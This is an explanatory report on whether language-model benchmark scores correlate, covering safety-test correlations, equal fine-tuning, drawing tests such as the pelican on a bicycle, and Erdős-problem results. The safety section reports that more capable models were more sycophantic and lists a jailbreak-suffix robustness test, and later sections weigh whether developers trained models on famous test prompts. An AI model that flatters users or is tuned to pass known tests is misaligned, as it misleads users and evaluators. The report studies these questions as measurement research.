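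The same arithmetic shows that a small change in the chance of an acceptable next idea can change the score a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it, but this simple model implies that the chance rose by only about two percentage points.

Results broken down by subject are fairer evidence that a model's capabilities are uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did well on condensed-matter physics and less well on nanoscience.

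### Safety measures

The clearest low correlations come from tests of how models behave. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. If they do not, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, including Llama 3 70B, on twelve capability benchmarks. They used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. They call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

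| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear context | Answers correctly when the context settles the question | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people more equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows weaker stereotypes | 0.29 |
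| Calibration error | States a confidence closer to its actual accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG attack | Resists harmful requests with computer-generated suffixes | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Shows less bias when the context leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less of use in making biological weapons | −0.88 |

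(The figure for calibration error is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects.)

A strongly negative correlation is not unicorrelation, because general capability still predicts the score. The more capable models were more sycophantic, so their capability would have predicted their sycophancy fairly well. WMDP's correlation is negative only because right answers to its questions about dangerous biology lower a model's score. Scored as an ordinary knowledge test, it would correlate with capability at 0.88.

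The candidates for unicorrelation are in the middle of the table. With 26 models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.2 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation remains possible. There is some further evidence for calibration error, which has a correlation of 0.03 among base models, which have had no chat training, and 0.15 among 44 image classifiers. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a test is good, and some of these scores may be mostly noise.

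Whether calibration stands apart also depends on how it is measured. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model has the better (lower) Brier score. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.96, whereas the correlation was only 0.20 for calibration error, which leaves out the part due to accuracy. Calibration therefore stands apart when measured by calibration error, but not when measured by the Brier score.

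ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly test a model's knowledge, while the tests with low or negative correlations mostly concern how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction for the ethics tests but advise against relying on it without measuring, because intuition had been a poor guide to their results. One possible reason for the pattern is that training a model for conversation can change its behavior without changing its general capability much. For example, chat models had calibration errors 11.5% higher on average than base models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have reduced some of the sycophancy through training.

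### Unequal preparation

In 2023, one of OpenAI's completion models, which continue a text instead of answering in a conversation, played chess far better than chat models that were stronger overall. Unlike the clock and olympiad examples, this case compares several models on one task, and it reverses their usual order. A few models are not enough to estimate a correlation, but the reversal suggests a widely applicable explanation, which is that two models of similar general ability may have been prepared very differently for a task. Their training data may have contained different amounts of it, or later training may have moved them away from its format.

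In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this by giving every model the same preparation. They used 61 openly available models from six families and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and cover grammar, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

1. They tested every model on every benchmark as it was.
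2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, passing through them five times. This made 1,464 fine-tuned models.
3. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. They tested each fine-tuned model on that benchmark's test questions and ranked the models again.

The comparison of rankings used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 afterwards, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models before and 88% after. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% within the Qwen family.

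If scores follow a normal distribution, the original tau of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73. This matches Epoch AI's median, so the original disagreement was of an ordinary size. A tau of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. If these models are typical, much of the specific variance in ordinary benchmark results comes from unequal preparation.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated some apparent outliers. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without offering a choice of answers, had an average tau of only 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. Someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that recalling facts was an independent capability.

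All MMLU subjects use the same four-option format, so a model that has practised the format benefits in every subject. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* reports correlations between 56 MMLU subjects across 4,272 models, with a median of 0.92 and a low of 0.49. These correlations would probably be lower among independently built models, since 98% of the sample are community-made variants of a fairly small number of originals.

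Fine-tuning might conceivably have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on pages written after the models' release. Among base models, the ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning already agreed with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 among models trained to follow instructions, which they attribute to instruction training making perplexity unreliable.

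Two features of the study make its benchmarks more likely to agree on how models rank. First, the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a 200-fold difference in size will put models in much the same order on almost any test once other differences are removed. Comparing models of equal size would be a stricter test of agreement. Second, Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. That was sensible for a study of equally prepared models, but an ability that brief training does not improve is the kind that might stand apart from the rest.

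The models are also small by current standards, and the benchmarks include no long tasks with software. The gaps are still real for anyone using a model without adapting it, because a model that hasn't been prepared for a task will do it badly, even if a few thousand examples would fix that.

### One ability or many?

Comparing models after equal preparation provides evidence on Epoch AI's question of whether benchmark scores reflect one deep ability or many separate ones that developers improve together. If the abilities were quite separate, we would have no reason to expect a model that gains most from training on arithmetic to also gain most from training on common sense. Yet after fine-tuning, the average tau between mathematics and common-sense benchmarks was 0.72, close to the average for all pairs. This and the perplexity result favour a single underlying ability, at least for question-answering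 by small models.

Language models could have many separate abilities even if their scores on different tests rise together. Models learn from text that contains arithmetic, medicine and common sense side by side, so a developer who uses more text, or a larger model, improves all of them at once.

To test these accounts against each other, researchers could train matched models with and without material on one subject. If the model trained without it were also worse at distant subjects, that would suggest the subjects share something. Researchers could also track an ability that developers have neglected across successive models. If there is one deep ability, the models should rank in about the same order on the neglected task as they do elsewhere. If there are many, their ranking on that task should bear little relation to their rankings elsewhere, and a model should stand out mainly when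 its developer has worked on something similar.

Existing results are mixed. AI companies are unlikely to train models specifically to hunt for tokens in boxes, yet average scores on the three neuropsychological tests followed general ability closely, as the deep account predicts. However, calibration error hardly followed capability, and the differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on scientific ideas seem to reflect separate choices by developers. A broad common ability seems to account for most of the variation in tests of knowledge and reasoning, with developers' choices adding smaller differences. For habits of behaviour, those choices may matter more than general ability.

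### Gaps between known points

A model can be unreliable from one question to the next even if a single ability determines its average score. Gans shows how this could happen by placing tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line like a random walk, so answers tend to differ more the further apart two tasks are. The system has the right answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. It estimates the answers between two neighbouring known points by drawing a straight line from one to the other, which gives the best available guess.

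For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error of that guess is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length.

A random task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, as on Gans's bridge. The gap around it has an average length of 2/λ, twice the ordinary average of 1/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that a gap of ordinary average length would give. If there is one known point for every 10 units, the average gap is 10 units long, but the gap around a random task averages 20. About 14% of gaps are longer than 20 units, and they contain 41% of the tasks. The same percentages apply to gaps longer than twice the average, however many known points there are.

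The model helps explain why benchmarks can be strongly correlated even when single answers are unpredictable. The expected error varies between random tasks with a standard deviation of about 89% of its average, but averaging over 100 tasks in different gaps reduces this to about 9%. If one system has 50% more known points than another, its average error is a third lower, so two benchmarks of 100 scattered tasks will nearly always rank the systems in the same order, while two single tasks often will not. A narrow test whose questions all fall within one gap would behave like a single task and could correlate weakly with all other tests.

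According to Gans, a user who cannot see the gaps has to accept the average error on every task, so relying on the system is worthwhile only if that average is tolerable. Seeing the gaps lets a user keep to tasks near the known points and gain something even from a system with a poor average. A system that stated its confidence accurately would give users this advantage. Unfortunately, calibration error improved little with capability in the 2024 results.

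All this assumes that known points are equally likely everywhere. Gans notes that uneven density would create regions that stay hard even for large systems. The effect on correlations depends on whether developers' models have few known points in the same regions. If they do, every model will be weak there, but their ranking will not change much. If each developer fills in different regions, the ranking will change from one region to another, and some tests will correlate less with the rest.

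### Skills that training does not require

Tsiokos offers an explanation that relies less on missing data. In this October 2026 study, small networks learned a game in which each board spreads four weights over five slots. A high total weight in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. The switch determines the odds for the next board. To predict well, a network has to work out the total in slot 1 and remember the switch, but it never needs the totals in the other four slots.

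Tsiokos trained simple classifiers to read the totals from a network's internal state, to see which ones the network had worked out. At the start of the network's training, the classifiers read the slot 1 total correctly on 26–37% of boards, and by the end on 97–98%. For the other four slots, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. With a more powerful classifier, accuracy fell less, from about 60% to 38%, so the information had become harder to read without necessarily disappearing. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any slot might matter, all five totals became readable on 88–95% of boards.

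This resembles the world of many abilities on a small scale. The skill needed for the training goal improved, while similar skills that were not needed became less accessible. But the two games are only loosely comparable, because they differ in more than the number of slots that matter.

Even the skill that training did require was uneven. Three later networks misclassified 473 boards in total, and 433 of those had slot 1 totals within one unit of a category boundary, although only 4% of all possible boards are that close. The three networks shared a design and a training method and differed only in their random seeds, yet they misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. Some of the differences between models on a narrow test could also be due to this kind of chance, and repeating the test on the same models would give the same differences.

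Other experiments kept the training data the same and changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to output the totals, mostly correctly, but did not use that output in their predictions. When Tsiokos connected the output to the predictions, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Networks given the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were supplied as ordinary numbers. After a single training step aimed only at prediction, networks that had computed every total perfectly were exact on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences. Gaps in the data cannot explain these differences, so a model may fail a task because it does not use a skill it has learned, or because later training has damaged that skill.

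These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained only three for each condition, on one family of artificial games. The percentages therefore do not measure how often language models fail for the same reasons. Language models also learn from text that calls on many skills, so there may be fewer skills that their training never requires. Tsiokos leaves the question open and suggests a test for larger systems. Researchers would choose a task with a known intermediate step and check which parts of that step the model learns, whether its answers depend on them, and whether they survive further training.

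## Can one drawing stand in for a benchmark?

A single drawing can distinguish a strong language model from one released years earlier, but it does not reliably show which of two current models is more capable. Language models draw by writing code that other software turns into a picture. People have used these drawings to judge models since 2023 because anyone can assess a picture at a glance, and a few researchers have tested the practice by running trials and counting the results.

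### The unicorn

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Bubeck said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he had tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis on the model, but each time he wondered whether it was repeating something from the internet. One night he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific documents. He chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loves them. The drawing was imperfect and rather abstract, but it had the parts that make a unicorn, such as a horn and a tail.

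Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had not copied the drawing, since nobody would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language, and he says further experiments confirmed this. He also concluded that the model had the concept of a unicorn: "It really understands what is a unicorn." He distrusted benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen them in training and because most were too easy for it.

Choosing an unlikely request was a sensible precaution against GPT-4 copying an existing drawing. If the drawing was new, it is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine what it had learned about unicorns with what it had learned about TikZ, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed, whether it could draw something else, such as a lobster, or whether models that draw well are also good at other things.

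Critics of the paper mostly attacked its general claims. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, told Wired (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". But one objection applies directly to the unicorn. The scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in Communications of the ACM that outsiders could not check whether any success was new, because they had no access to GPT-4's training data. He also passed on a colleague's warning that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, which would make new test cases harder to find.

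The unicorn drawing also had no agreed pass mark. *Beyond Words* (2023) uses the same request as a worked example. It accepts any code that sketches a unicorn, and notes that people may disagree about how closely the figure has to resemble one.

### Counting the drawings

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues asked GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and Davinci, to draw 100 shapes, 100 objects and 100 whole scenes with code in four programming languages, including TikZ. Online workers then compared more than 20,000 of the images in pairs. They preferred GPT-4's drawings to GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5's to Davinci's, for all three kinds of subject.

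GPT-4's lead over its predecessors was therefore real, not the result of one lucky drawing. However, all the models had trouble drawing digits in every language, and GPT-3.5 could not draw them properly even after several rounds of feedback. Someone who had seen only a good unicorn would be unlikely to guess that digits were harder.

GPT-4 did less well on scientific figures. In *AutomaTikZ* (2023), one annotator compared TikZ figures made by people, GPT-4 and two models with 13 billion parameters. The human figures were clearly the best. GPT-4's were the simplest and ranked last for quality, though the three models were close together. A single annotator's judgments are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model's rank depends on what people ask it to draw, even within TikZ.

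### The pelican

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, has given new models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" since 2024. SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles. The prompt became a regular part of model releases, and Willison's tag page *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026) lists 163 posts.

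Willison meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. But in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) wrote that better drawings had usually come from more useful models. The first pelicans, from October 2024, were junk, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, drew some that a publisher could use. He based this correlation on his own impressions of the drawings and the models' usefulness, not on scores for each.

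The quality of a model's pelican drawing never perfectly matched the quality of the model. In November 2025, the reputation for best model passed rapidly between companies. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, thought Google's Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican of that period, although most practitioners considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the best model.

The test failed more clearly on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Willison ran a compressed version of the Qwen model, a 20.9 GB file, on his laptop. It drew the bicycle frame correctly, while Opus got the frame wrong, then got it wrong in a different way at its highest reasoning setting. Suspecting that Alibaba might have trained for the pelican test, Willison tried a reserve prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing.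 He very much doubted that the laptop model was more powerful or useful than Opus, and concluded that the quality of a model's pelican drawing, which had loosely tracked its usefulness, no longer did.

Willison's conclusion rests on five drawings, two by Qwen and three by Opus, which he alone judged, knowing which model had made each. If the models drew equally well, Qwen would still win both prompts a quarter of the time. He also judged the two prompts by different standards. Qwen won the first because it drew the bicycle frame correctly. It won the second partly because its flamingo wore sunglasses and a bow tie, even though its unicycle's spokes were too long. Willison called Opus's flamingo competent but dull, although the prompt had not asked for charm.

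Willison is probably right that Opus was the more useful model. If so, ranking the two models by their pelican drawings gives the wrong order, but one misranked pair is little evidence of how strongly drawing quality and usefulness correlate across all models.

### Did developers train for the pelican?

If a developer had trained its model on this one prompt, a good drawing of a pelican would not even be evidence of skill at drawing. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that he would catch any developer who tried this, because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles and those drawings would be noticeably worse. He also quoted a denial from an OpenAI employee.

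Dylan Castillo turned this idea into an experiment in July 2026. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 images. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max.

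Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each image from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and Castillo averaged the three scores. If an image failed to render, Castillo asked for another, which happened only 11 times.

The famous drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, came 42nd of the 48 combinations. Averaged over all models, pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. Planes did slightly worse than bicycles, but some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it, so with a clearer word bicycles might have come last.

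A low rank doesn't rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for the average difficulty of each combination. For each developer, it estimates how well its drawings score in general, any extra for pelicans, any extra for bicycles, and any further extra for the two together. Suppose a developer's drawings score 0.2 points above average in general, with another 0.1 for pelicans and 0.1 for bicycles. Its pelican on a bicycle should then score 0.4 above the average for that combination. If it scored 0.9 above, the extra 0.5 would suggest that the developer had trained on that prompt.

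Castillo found no convincing boost of this kind:

- The extra on pelicans ranged from −0.11 to 0.14 points, and no developer's was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.25).
- The extra on bicycles ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's had a p-value of 0.022.
- The largest extra on the exact combination was 0.35 for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12.

Gemini's result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold if it were the only test. But Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each of seven developers, and chance alone would produce about one such result (21 × 0.05). Correcting for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002.

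Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination of animal and vehicle always faced the same way. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures and 78% of all the pelican pictures faced right, as did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters and 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Repeated details were no more typical of the pelican than of other subjects. Every picture of a flamingo in a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

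### What the grid could have missed

The experiment could have missed a modest boost. Castillo reports intervals averaging about ±0.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale. With an interval that wide, a true boost of 0.6 would reach significance only about half the time. The p-values imply that some intervals were narrower, roughly ±0.23 for Gemini's bicycles and ±0.44 for GLM's pelican on a bicycle. The boost for that exact combination is the hardest to estimate because each developer has only three drawings of it.

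The regression compares each developer with the average, so it would also have missed a boost that all of them shared. If all seven had trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, the analysis would treat the combination as easier to draw. Only the raw rank is evidence against this, and a very hard subject could still rank 42nd after some training.

Another weakness is that Castillo relied on one AI judge, Luna, without checking whether it would give the same marks twice. *VectorGym* (2026) compared AI judges with about 674 ratings from 17 engineers and designers. The judge that agreed best with people varied from task to task, and agreement was lower for drawings made from a written description, the kind Castillo asked for. Luna also comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, but any favouritism would raise the marks for all of Terra's drawings, so it would not make Terra seem especially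 good at pelicans.

The largest gap, which Castillo points out, is that the grid can't distinguish a developer with a better model from one that trained its model to draw in SVG generally, since that training would improve every cell. This possibility is realistic. In February 2026, Google's Jeff Dean posted an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and several similar scenes. By October, Willison (2026) described Google as the only company whose staff he knew had invested in SVG specifically.

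Such training can make a model better at drawing than its other abilities would suggest. *VFIG* (2026) presents a model trained to turn pictures of figures into SVG. Judges preferred its version to Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 41.9% of trials and Claude's in another 41.9%. The value of this result depends on the judges, who were five of the paper's own authors. *TikZilla* (2026) includes an example in which a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for TikZ produced a working figure, while GPT-4o's code failed to compile. That example was selected, and in another, GPT-5 followed the description more accurately than the small model did.

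Unequal preparation of this kind might explain the April result. If Alibaba had given its small model more practice at drawing than Anthropic gave Opus, Qwen could have drawn better without being the better model overall. Castillo's experiment can't confirm or rule this out, because it included neither April model. Willison's reserve prompt can't either, because a flamingo on a unicycle is similar enough to a pelican on a bicycle to benefit from the same training.

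The grid supports using the pelican as a rough sample of drawing skill. Castillo noticed that when a developer's models drew good pelicans on bicycles, they also drew the other combinations well. The grid doesn't show whether drawing skill is a good sign of general capability.

### Across years and on a single day

Tests of a wide range of models suggest that drawing ability and general capability rise together. *SVGauge* (2025) had eight language models draw pictures for 333 prompts. The smaller models struggled to produce even basic SVG images, while the larger ones usually wrote valid code. *SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 models with 2,377 queries about understanding, editing and generating SVG. Proprietary models beat open ones, every model did worse as the pictures became more complex, and training in reasoning helped more than size alone.

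Drawing quality can correlate with usefulness over such a range and still often misrank models of similar ability. Suppose the two correlate at 0.9 and both follow a normal distribution. If two models are two standard deviations apart in usefulness, as models from different years might be, the less useful one will draw better only about 0.2% of the time. If they are half a standard deviation apart, the less useful one will draw better about 23% of the time. These reversals are more common when each model is judged by a single drawing, because the same model draws better on some attempts than on others.

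The April result is more surprising the further apart the two models really were. With a correlation of 0.9, a gap of one standard deviation would give a reversal about 7% of the time, so some reversals would be expected over many releases. If the gap between the laptop model and Anthropic's new release was much larger, the reversal would suggest that the correlation had fallen below 0.9, or that one of the two models had unusual preparation for drawing.

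Willison's later posts fit this distinction. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, drew a terrible pelican and scored 9 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, drew a good one and scored 38. In September 2026 he found that GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol at any setting. He also wrote that month that comparing different companies' models by their pelicans might no longer make much sense, though he still found the drawings useful for comparing models within one family.

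Even that narrower use is unreliable. Willison (2026) judged the pelicans from Meta's Muse Ember comparable to those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much, and found that Ember's drawings did not improve steadily with more reasoning. Once most models can draw a sound bicycle, comparing their drawings is largely a matter of taste. Willison thought Claude Fable 5.1's best pelican had less flair than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, but acknowledged that he hadn't asked for flair.

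The pelican has also lost the novelty that made the unicorn interesting. Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning began by identifying the request as "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". The model could have learned about the test from the many web pages that discuss it, so this does not prove deliberate training. In *Unicorn-Test*, a less famous collection of TikZ unicorns, brsolo warns that it is not a good test and hopes that it is too silly for anyone to game. Willison used to say much the same about the pelican.

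A single prompt can also fail for reasons unrelated to drawing. In September 2026 Willison twice asked Claude Opus 5.5, at its maximum reasoning setting, to draw a pelican. Both times the model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while still planning the picture, and returned no drawing. A month later Opus 5.5 still had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index.

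## How do feats in mathematics and research compare with success rates?

Language models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but they solve only a small share of such problems when testers count every attempt. Most of this gap exists because open problems are far harder than the questions on most benchmarks and because companies choose which successes to announce. There is almost no evidence so far that skill at open problems is unrelated to other mathematical skill.

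### Solved problems and open ones

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, after Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problems. Those problems all have known answers. The same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that Astra had solved two of 68 problems that nobody had solved before.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised the 68 problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 such problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI had already solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For this test he picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution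 in a high-level journal.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes its reasons for the test from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom write that a company's announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator" if we don't know how many problems it tried.

Each conjecture is stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It works without human help or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks the proof against the original statement, so a model can't pass by proving something easier.

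Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a success rate of 2.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems, or 7.4%.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
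| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have this property, and so does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set's largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. This would be a notable result from a human mathematician, and Astra found it in two of four attempts.

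### What the budget and the denominator change

Astra's successes are concentrated on a few problems, so its 3% success rate is not its chance of solving each one. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, solved three others in four attempts out of ten, and never solved the 56 problems in the last row. Given an open problem, Astra will probably either solve it fairly reliably or still fail after a few more attempts.

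Astra succeeded in 14 of roughly 200 attempts, or about 7%, which differs from its success rate per problem. Ten of the 14 successes were solutions to the same two problems, so a list of successful attempts would make Astra's range look wider than it is.

The score also depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it exceeded the limit. A limit of $405 would have made the score 3 out of 68, or 4.4%.

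At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Across all the attempts, the average was about $44,000 per solved problem, and the three solutions beyond the original two cost over $60,000 each. Spending more produces more solutions, but at these prices the number of solved problems rises much more slowly than the total cost.

Writing a proof in Lean can be a large project in itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem, in an 18-page paper. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it could not write in Lean for $300, in which case its score understates its mathematical ability.

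Models do much better on research problems with short proofs. The First Proof project uses questions that arose in mathematicians' own work, which they had solved but not published. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI tried all ten first-round problems in February 2026. After experts rejected one proof that OpenAI had been confident in, the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct. The attempts involved some human prompting. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and referees passed at least one answer to 7 of the 10 problems. A problem counted if any of the four systems solved it, so each system may have scored below 70% on its own.

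The drop from 97.6% to 2.9% therefore reflects a much harder task, which required writing a proof on a tight budget, and is little evidence about correlation. Both figures come from tests that count every problem, so a company's choice of examples can't explain the gap either. Four of the five models scored zero on the Erdős problems, so the scores vary too little to measure a correlation. The limited evidence suggests a positive correlation, since the one model that solved any of them had also nearly completed Tier 4.

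### Results that OpenAI chose to publish

Success rates are harder to calculate from OpenAI's own announcements. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) noticed that it did not include the number of problems on which the model had spent money without finding a solution. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs could still be correct, but they are weaker evidence that the model can find new ideas.

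In the far larger release of 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of separate results is closer to 372 than to 722. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which provides a rough denominator. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results that it judged significant enough.

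Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, of which there are about 234, lowers the rate to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% is a loose estimate. The true rate would be higher if OpenAI left out correct solutions to problems it considered minor, and lower if any of the proofs are mistaken. At least two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not come from the standard procedure, so they may have had far more computing time than the rest. Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Unless OpenAI publishes both lists of problems, nobody can tell whether the second list was harder.

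The 4,000 problems may not be a fair sample of the questions that mathematicians ask. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anybody at OpenAI, had generated some of the questions, because they were very specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not reply when a journalist asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the sample may be skewed towards questions that suited the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would settle much of the doubt about the sample.

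### How much of the October release has a formal proof

About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done this for the release as a whole. Some results are easier to check than others. For example, the statement about the zeta function is only nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

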